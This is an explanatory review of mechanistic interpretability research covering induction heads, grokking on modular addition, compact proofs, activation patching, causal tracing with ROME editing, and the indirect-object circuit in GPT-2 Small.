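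A one-layer model can sometimes imitate induction. Its tokenizer may encode "Ralph" as one token after a space but as "R" and "alph" elsewhere, such as after a quotation mark. A head can then attend from "R" to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph". This works because the earlier name is a single token, so no information has to move between positions first.

Induction heads in real models are more complicated than the idealised version. After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a bug in the software behind their diagram of which heads compose. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so they probably match on more than one token. GPT-2 seems to contain another mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and copies its *position*, and the induction head shifts that position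 forward by one. This produces the same behaviour through Q-composition instead of K-composition, so seeing a head continue repeated text isn't enough to tell how it works.

### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Language models predict a text better as they read more of it, and they can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers call both abilities in-context learning. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of every size, though they called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

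"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" follows 34 transformers through training. Some were small attention-only models with one to six layers, some were similar models with MLP layers, six were full-scale models with up to 13 billion parameters, and the rest had a modified architecture. The paper measures in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

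In every model with more than one layer, this measure jumped early in training from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then hardly changed. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared in the same window, which was roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training according to the paper, or 1 to 3 billion for the small models. The overall loss curve also had a visible bump in that window. One-layer models had neither the jump nor induction heads.

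The change also shows up in predictions of single words. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the model is much better after the jump at finishing "The Dursleys", which has appeared before. It is worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction head would make the same mistake by predicting "Dursley" again.

The paper makes six arguments and rates each one. These are its ratings for the stronger claim, that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning:

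| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and the learning appear together in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces the learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No test |
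| The same heads also match abstract patterns | None | None | Plausibility |
| The mechanism, read from the weights, should help | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Large models resemble small ones on these measures | None | None | Analogy |

The ablations are the best evidence. When the researchers removed individual heads from small attention-only models, they found that almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In models with MLP layers, removing a head also disturbs what later layers do with its output, so the effect is harder to interpret. The researchers had no ablations for their full-scale models.

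The change to the architecture was clever. The researchers let each head blend the key at every position with the key at the position before:

key(*j*) = *s* · *K* *x*(*j*) + (1 − *s*) · *K* *x*(*j* − 1), where training sets *s* between 0 and 1

This supplies the missing *j* − 1 directly, so one layer is enough for an induction head. One-layer models with this change did show the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. These results are hard to explain if induction heads play no part in the jump. But they show only that induction heads are sufficient for a jump of this kind, and large models may have other mechanisms as well.

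For large models, the evidence is mainly about timing. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each full-scale model, compared with 200 for the small ones, so a coincidence in timing would be less surprising. They also point out a plausible common cause. A model may first learn to combine heads across layers at the time of the jump, which would make induction heads and many other circuits possible.

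Later work has looked more closely at the jump. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers trained on Markov chains, sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. The transformers first treat all tokens as equally likely, then use how often each token has occurred in the sequence, and then switch rapidly to using which token follows which. The simpler solution seems to delay the better one. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) still wrote in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that relatively little was known about how induction heads emerge and how much they vary.

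### Copying that isn't quite copying

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that passes the random-token test from the weekend exercise and also raises the logit of the token it attends to. A head that meets this definition can also do other things on ordinary text.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes two induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that do more than copy repeated text. One also attends from a sentence in one language to the next relevant word of its translation in another. The other was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. From each colon, about 65% of this head's attention went to earlier lines of the correct type, even when a line of the wrong type shared a word with the current one.

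"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" suggests that these heads perform a looser form of induction, matching tokens with similar meanings rather than identical tokens. This is a reasonable guess, since earlier layers could give "grape" and "kiwi" similar vectors before the head reads them. But the researchers couldn't reverse-engineer these heads, and a few chosen examples don't show how much of in-context learning works this way.

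Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning gave nearly the same score to a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model, although the large one is far better at learning tasks from examples. They found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which come before the span the measure covers. They reported this as an unexplained curiosity, but it suggests that the score misses much of what people usually mean by in-context learning.

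### The challenge from function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) directly tested in-context learning in its more familiar sense. They gave models ten examples of a task and then a new case, and counted correct answers. They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose output seems to encode which task the examples demonstrate.

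To find these heads, the paper averages a head's output over many correct prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word. It then shuffles the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and inserts the average output while the model processes that prompt. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head was carrying information about the task. The paper scores induction heads with the random-token test instead.

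They did this in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5 to 15%. But the scores are correlated. A typical function-vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranks about as high on the function-vector score.

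This correlation matters for the ablations. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, accuracy on 19 tasks fell more than when they removed random heads, as earlier studies had found. When they removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell about as much as it did with random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot. The gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally. This variation also counts against strong versions of universality, since the same kind of head can matter a lot in one model and little in another.

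The result flipped on the older measure, which compares the loss at token 50 with the loss at token 500. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. Olsson and colleagues had distinguished the two and chosen the broader one, but many later readers took the result to be about few-shot learning.

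The new study also has weaknesses. It describes the 2022 work as a study of attention-only models with one to three layers, which leaves out the large models, although the strongest causal evidence did come from small ones. It selects function-vector heads by their causal effect on example-based tasks and tests them on other example-based tasks, but selects induction heads by their attention to random tokens. This favors the function-vector heads, even though the selection and test tasks are separate. Because the study spares heads that score highly as both types, it shows that a model can do without its *pure* induction heads, but not that matching and copying contribute nothing in the mixed ones. It is also puzzling that removing either kind of head from the study's smallest models barely affected the older measure, since Olsson and colleagues found large effects in their own small models.

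For now, the safest claim is that induction heads are real, common, and important for continuing repeated text, but probably not the main mechanism by which larger models learn a task from examples. The 2022 paper's definitions and first four arguments are worth reading closely. Its long table of graphs for all 34 models is for reference, and the dense summary of reverse engineering in the fifth argument makes sense only after reading the framework paper. Nanda's *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, a recorded discussion by one of the paper's co-authors, covers part of the 2022 paper for people who prefer to listen. The most useful pages of Yin and Steinhardt's paper explain why earlier studies reached a different answer.

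They also found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads and change during training, while none change in the other direction. They speculate that induction is a stepping stone that a model drops once it has learned something better. If so, few-shot learning could still begin with the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues saw, even though the heads that formed then had a different function by the end of training.

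## A small network explained in full: modular addition

Elhage and colleagues read an algorithm from the weights of a two-layer model but left most of the model's behavior unexplained. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) picked a task simple enough that they could hope to explain an entire network. The task was to add two numbers modulo a prime, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by the prime. Clocks do the same with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

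In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found that a small network trained on this kind of task could fit its training examples perfectly, fail on new ones, and then learn to solve the new ones long afterwards. They called this grokking. One proposed explanation was that many settings of the weights fit the training examples, and training might wander among them until it hits, by chance, one that works in general. In that case, nothing inside the network should show progress before its performance on new examples jumps.

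Nanda and colleagues used the prime 113, so there were 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and they trained on 30% of them. Their main network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, which read prompts of the form "a b =". It had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000.

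### Addition on a circle

The network places the numbers around a circle. For a prime *P* and a whole number *k*, the number *a* gets the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*P*. Numbers that differ by *P* land on the same point, so the circle takes care of the remainder. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding converts *a* and *b* into the cosines and sines of *wa* and *wb*.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

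   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

3. For every candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute

   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

4. The logit for *c* is a weighted sum of these terms over a few values of *k*, called frequencies.

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so every term peaks at the right answer.

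Take modulus 7, with *a* = 3 and *b* = 6. The sum is 9, so the answer is 2. With *k* = 1, each step around the circle is about 51.4°, which puts 3 at 154.3° and 6 at 308.6°. Their cosines are −0.90 and 0.62, and their sines are 0.43 and −0.78. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) ≈ −0.22 and a sine of about 0.97. Those belong to the angle 102.9°, where the number 2 sits. The scores are:

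| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Using two frequencies instead of one increases the right answer's lead over its neighbours from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers on the circle, the lead from a single frequency can be even smaller. At *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, but it scores −0.990 at *k* = 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

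### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves using a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. In the embedding matrix, all but six frequencies were negligible, and later parts of the network used five of those six. The attention patterns, neurons and logits were periodic too. These patterns were suggestive, but a network could contain waves without using them in this way.

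They then examined the weights that connect neurons to logits. These weights almost exactly matched ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the neurons' activations closely followed the corresponding cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) or sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), which explained over 90% of the variance. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

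The ablations tested whether the network relied on this mechanism. When the researchers replaced those 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy didn't change. When they kept only the five frequencies in the logits, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing (about 4.73).

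The collapse to below chance is better evidence than the 70% improvement, which was tiny in absolute terms because the original loss was only 0.00000024. Together, the two ablations show that the five frequencies are enough for the task and that the network has no backup method. Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four frequencies.

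### Before the jump

Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier snapshots of the network. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in behaviour. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data when only those frequencies are removed, which should barely change the loss of a network that has memorised its examples.

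| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

In the middle phase the network appears to make no progress, but its performance on the training data depends more and more on the key frequencies. The test loss drops only when the network discards what it memorised. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, seems to drive both changes, since the algorithm works with smaller weights than memorisation requires. These networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure, and with enough training data they generalised without delay. This is strong evidence against luck as the explanation.

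Researchers can't calculate these measures without knowing which frequencies the finished network will use, which seriously limits their usefulness. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues hoped such measures might one day help people anticipate new abilities in large models, but they could not predict when even this small network would improve.

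Later work supported the idea of two competing solutions. Barez and colleagues describe an account in which weight decay favours the circuit that produces the same output with smaller weights. This account correctly predicted that a network could also "ungrok", losing its general solution. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay before generalisation outside arithmetic, on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

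### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change to the architecture is enough to make a network learn a different algorithm for modular addition. They trained one ordinary one-layer transformer and one with constant attention, which gives every position equal weight. The ordinary transformer learned the method above, which they named the Clock, while the one with constant attention learned a different method, which they called the Pizza.

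The Clock has to multiply the two inputs together, and attention can do this, because a head multiplies its attention shares by what it copies. Constant attention can only average. The Pizza therefore takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and works out which slice of the disc it falls in. Its scores are

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are on the circle. It shrinks towards zero when they are on opposite sides, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. On the seven-point circle with *k* = 1, the numbers 3 and 6 are nearly opposite, so the first factor is 0.22 and the right answer's lead falls from 0.38 to 0.08. With *k* = 2, the same two numbers are neighbours and the factor is 0.90. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, so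 that inputs nearly opposite on one are closer together on another.

To test this, the researchers cut each network's embedding down to a single circle. The constant-attention network then got only 33% of sums right, and it failed at particular differences between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. The ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. On the isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

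"The Clock and the Pizza" also tests networks that blend constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions, and finds a sharp switch between the two algorithms as the proportion changes. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention before they learned the Clock. Some networks may use a mix of both algorithms.

A less famous result deserves as much attention. Only about a third of their one-layer networks passed a strict test for having circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% in networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those for future study. All of these networks had perfect accuracy, so no test of their answers could have told them apart. (Whether a network can have more than one correct explanation is a separate problem, and it belongs with the papers on testing explanations.)

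### From explanation to proof

Ablations test an explanation only on the inputs someone tried. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter test, which is to use the explanation to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy, with a proof much shorter than one that runs the network on every input. If the explanation is wrong or leaves a lot out, the proof should be long or guarantee only an accuracy below the network's true accuracy.

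Their task was even simpler than modular addition. A one-layer transformer with a single head and no MLP layer reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. It does so by attending much more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each step up) and copying what it attends to. They trained 151 of these networks, with an average accuracy of 99.92%, and tried 102 proof strategies on them. Three of the strategies show the trade-off:

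| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing; it runs all 17 million or so inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The separation of the network into attention, copying and a direct path | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also what each of those parts does | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force. Roughly, a network of this kind that succeeds on sequences with at most three different numbers must also succeed on mixtures of them, so there are far fewer cases to check. The proofs that take even less computation replace a matrix with a simple approximation and assume that the approximation error does as much damage as possible. Gross and colleagues call this a *pessimal ablation*. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fit the approximation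 better, which suggests that proofs can be used to measure how faithful an explanation is.

The same worst-case assumption is the method's main weakness. Small leftover errors in several matrices probably cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for them adding up unless someone can explain why they don't. In one case this made the guarantee worthless. The researchers expected the same problem in larger models, which have many more matrices to multiply.

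Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, brought the method back to modular addition and pointed out a gap in the earlier work. Nanda and colleagues had shown what went into the MLP layer and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had simply run the layer on every input. In Pizza networks, Yip and colleagues found, the neurons carry out numerical integration, the school method of estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the total approximates

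∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] · cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), over a full circle of φ

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and φ is an angle that differs between neurons. In the main network, the estimate was off by only 3% to 5%. The quick proof could guarantee only that the error was below 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. So the explanation was much better than the proof could show.

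They also noticed that the complete logits of this Pizza network fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula. Each neuron has a weaker second wave at twice the main frequency, which helps with the opposite pairs that the Pizza handles badly. Zhong and colleagues had seen similar paired circles but thought they mattered little to the predictions.

The best case for compact proofs comes from a dispute over how networks handle groups, a family of mathematical structures that includes modular addition and the reorderings of a set of objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) claimed that networks handle all groups with a generalised version of the trigonometric method. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) repeated the experiments on reorderings of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation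 networks* (2024) then found that both explanations had missed much of the internal structure, and used compact proofs to check a new one. The proofs worked for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the networks where they failed turned out not to fit the explanation.

### Does it matter that little was built on it?

Nanda's 2024 remark that nothing important had properly built on the grokking paper needs some interpretation, because plenty of papers start from it. But nearly all of them study arithmetic or other toy tasks. The original analysis depended on conditions that a language model doesn't meet: the researchers could run every possible input, the mathematics was already well understood, and the whole network did one job. The paper itself says that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that its measures apply only to this task. (How a large language model adds two numbers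 is a question that researchers later approached with attribution graphs.)

The paper is still a fair standard of rigour because it combines readings of the weights, formulas for individual neurons, and ablations that could have refuted its account. It's also a reason to be cautious about the word "fully", which appears in its abstract, because the MLP layer remained a black box for almost two years afterwards.

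Recent papers have mostly addressed two new questions. The first is whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both follow one template, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each neuron is active only for answers that lie close together on its circle, and combining neurons with different frequencies leaves one candidate. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

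McCracken and colleagues tested many more architectures and settings than the earlier papers did, so the shared pattern is probably real. But the template is loose enough to fit both algorithms, and no one could infer from it alone that a single Pizza circle fails on opposite inputs. Which description is better depends on what someone wants to predict. McCracken and colleagues also admit that they don't know why one-layer networks without a trained embedding use every available frequency while the others use a handful.

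The other question is where the waves come from. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks from the start of training and again finds three stages, with weight decay pruning the frequencies the network doesn't need. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studies networks that got 0.4% of answers right because their training data was heavily mislabelled. It extracts the timing of the waves in their weights and uses it to build idealised networks, which got 95.8% right. The correct relationship between the waves was therefore already in the original weights, but the idealised design supplies part of the solution, so the result doesn't show that the original networks could nearly add. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to derive the waves from the training data, whereas earlier theory tended to assume that waves were the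 right way to describe the weights.

On a first reading, the grokking paper's account of the algorithm, its ablations and its three phases are worth reading slowly, as is the one-page appendix on why the network needs several frequencies. The appendices on other architectures are for reference. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, the three pieces of evidence for the Pizza matter most. The paper by Gross and colleagues is difficult, and most readers can stop after the results and the discussion of compounding errors, since the formal proofs are for people who want to write their own.

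## Finding where a behaviour is computed

The network that learned modular addition did nothing else, so every part of it was potentially relevant. A language model uses the same weights for thousands of tasks, so a researcher who wants to explain how it does one task first has to find the parts involved. The standard tool for this is activation patching.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A typical experiment has four steps:

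1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the second prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the first prompt, but overwrite one activation (say, the output of one MLP layer) with the saved value.
4. Measure how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeat for the other layers.

Patching finds only components that behave differently on the two prompts, so the choice of second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Using the Louvre prompt finds components that handle the landmark. Using an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would find components that handle the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" would find those that select which fact to recall. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching won't find a component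 that registers that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing on both.

### Direction, metric and ablation

Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and the other one "corrupted". Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run is *denoising*, and it tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run is *noising*, which tests whether the behaviour depends on the original activation. The two can give opposite answers. Suppose component C produces the output and reads from components A and B:

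| How C works | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
| C needs only one of A and B | Restores the behaviour | No effect |

Denoising can also overstate the importance of late components. In a hypothetical example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value already includes the head's effect. Denoising the head has no effect if "Peace" is still corrupted. Noising identifies both the head and the neuron as important.

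The choice of metric matters too. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference between the clean and corrupted answers, scaled so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 0 after the patch, the effect is 3/6, or 0.5. Probability is easier to understand but can miss components that work against the right answer, since a probability already close to zero can hardly fall further. Some papers use KL divergence, which measures how much the model's whole set of predictions has changed.

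An ablation is like a patch, except that the replacement value does not come from a real run. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it contributes, including any constant amount that later layers rely on, so it can break behaviours unrelated to the head. Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant part and removes what varies between prompts. Using the output from another prompt is more precise, because it changes only what differs between the two prompts and uses a value the model actually produces. A head can therefore look vital under zero ablation but unimportant under the other two methods.

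### Where a model recalls a fact

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a job for the MLP layers. Leaving out constants, the output of an MLP layer is

MLP(*x*) = Σ *f*(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ, summed over the neurons

Here *k*ᵢ is the list of weights leading into neuron *i*, *v*ᵢ is the list of weights leading out, and *f* is the nonlinear function. Geva and colleagues call *k*ᵢ a key and *v*ᵢ a value. They conjectured that each key matches a pattern in the text so far and that its value favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) returns to this idea to compare it with learned features.

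In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising with three runs. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one internal state to its clean value, then measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

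Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. The MLP layers seemed responsible, because restoring their contributions there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. A second important site, in the last layers at the end of the prompt, was expected, since the model produces its answer there.

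Meng and colleagues then froze the MLP layers at their noisy values while restoring earlier states. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, which suggests that those states act through the MLP layers above them. Freezing attention instead did not produce this pattern. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject at the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

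The size of the peak depends heavily on the noise. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another real one instead of adding noise, using 145 pairs of prompts, the clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. The peak was two to five times higher with noise across their settings. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never normally reaches. In another task, noise made a helpful attention head look harmful. But they don't call the original result an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks replacing tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise.

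### Editing the fact

To test their hypothesis, Meng and colleagues changed the weights so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. They treated the second matrix of an MLP layer, *W*, as a memory. Unlike Geva and colleagues, they took the activations of all the layer's neurons together as one key. The new key *k* is the average of those activations at the end of the subject's name. They find the new value *v* by searching for an output that makes the model say "Paris" without changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". They then set

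*W*(new) = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) *u*ᵀ / (*u* · *k*), where *u* = *C*⁻¹*k*

*C* records how keys typically vary together in Wikipedia text. This method, called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), makes the new matrix map *k* exactly to *v* while disturbing other memories as little as possible. In the simplest case, where *C* has no effect and *k* is (1, 0), only the first column of *W* changes, so a subject with the key (0, 1) gets the same output as before.

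After ROME's edits, models gave the desired answer on 99.8% of 10,000 test facts, up from 22.2%. That alone is weak evidence about where the model recalls facts, because fine-tuning one layer reached 99.6%. Tests on false facts that could not have been in the model's training data gave stronger evidence. ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases and left other subjects unchanged, whereas competing methods did well on only one of the two. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) notes that later editing methods, including MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit, are still based on the assumption that early and middle MLP layers recall facts.

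### Why the location doesn't predict the best edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing a fact to a layer did little to predict whether editing that layer would work. It tested this separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. ROME's edits worked well in layer 6, its default for this model, even though tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers.

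The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. There was little variation to explain, because ROME succeeds more than 96% of the time in every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also repeated the test with other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the editing task used the same noisy input, but even then it was better to ignore the tracing results and edit an early-to-middle layer.

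Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up gradually in the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers add. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact. Tracing measures which states carry the information in the unedited model, not where an edit can override it. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is only a hypothesis, and a slightly odd one, since swapping a transformer's layers usually does serious damage.

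Tracing remains useful for finding the right token to edit, since edits at the last token of the subject worked better on average than edits at other tokens. But the common argument that a successful edit confirms the location no longer holds. The rebuttal's regression results and discussion are worth reading closely, while its many robustness checks can be left for later.

### The indirect-object circuit, head by head

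Causal tracing finds a region of the model, whereas in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to find every attention head behind one behaviour in GPT-2 Small and explain what each does. Most earlier work had either explained simple behaviours in small models or described complicated behaviours in larger models only in outline.

The behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable. The model gave the correct name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. Scores depend on what counts as success. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026)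 reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model when it has to predict the name as its next token.

The researchers worked backwards from the output with *path patching*, a form of noising that changes only what one component passes directly to another. Their corrupted sentences had three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. They found 26 heads in seven classes, listed here roughly in the order in which information passes through them:

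| Class of head | Acts at | Attends to | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Marks the name as a repeat and points to its first use |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
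| Name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Varies | Copies a name if the name movers are missing |

The three name mover heads give the indirect object 59% of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers passed names through each head's OV circuit and then the unembedding. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

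The four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) make the name movers attend to "Mary" by changing the name movers' queries. Patching those heads made the name movers give more attention to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name. Changing the position information from the duplicate-token and induction heads did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much.

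An induction head would ordinarily promote "went" after the second "John", because "went" followed the first one. In this circuit, other heads instead use the induction heads' output to find where "John" appeared before. Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens, and they could only guess why the negative name movers exist. These heads may make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

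### Is the circuit complete?

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways, the first of which was *faithfulness*. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the corrupted sentences. The average logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the performance. However, they left the MLP layers untouched, and the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP layer after the first, so the 87% doesn't mean that the circuit's 26 heads can do the task alone.

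Faithfulness also failed to identify the better explanation. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model. For *completeness*, the researchers removed the same set of heads, *K*, from the circuit *C* and the whole model *M*, and compared what was left:

incompleteness = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

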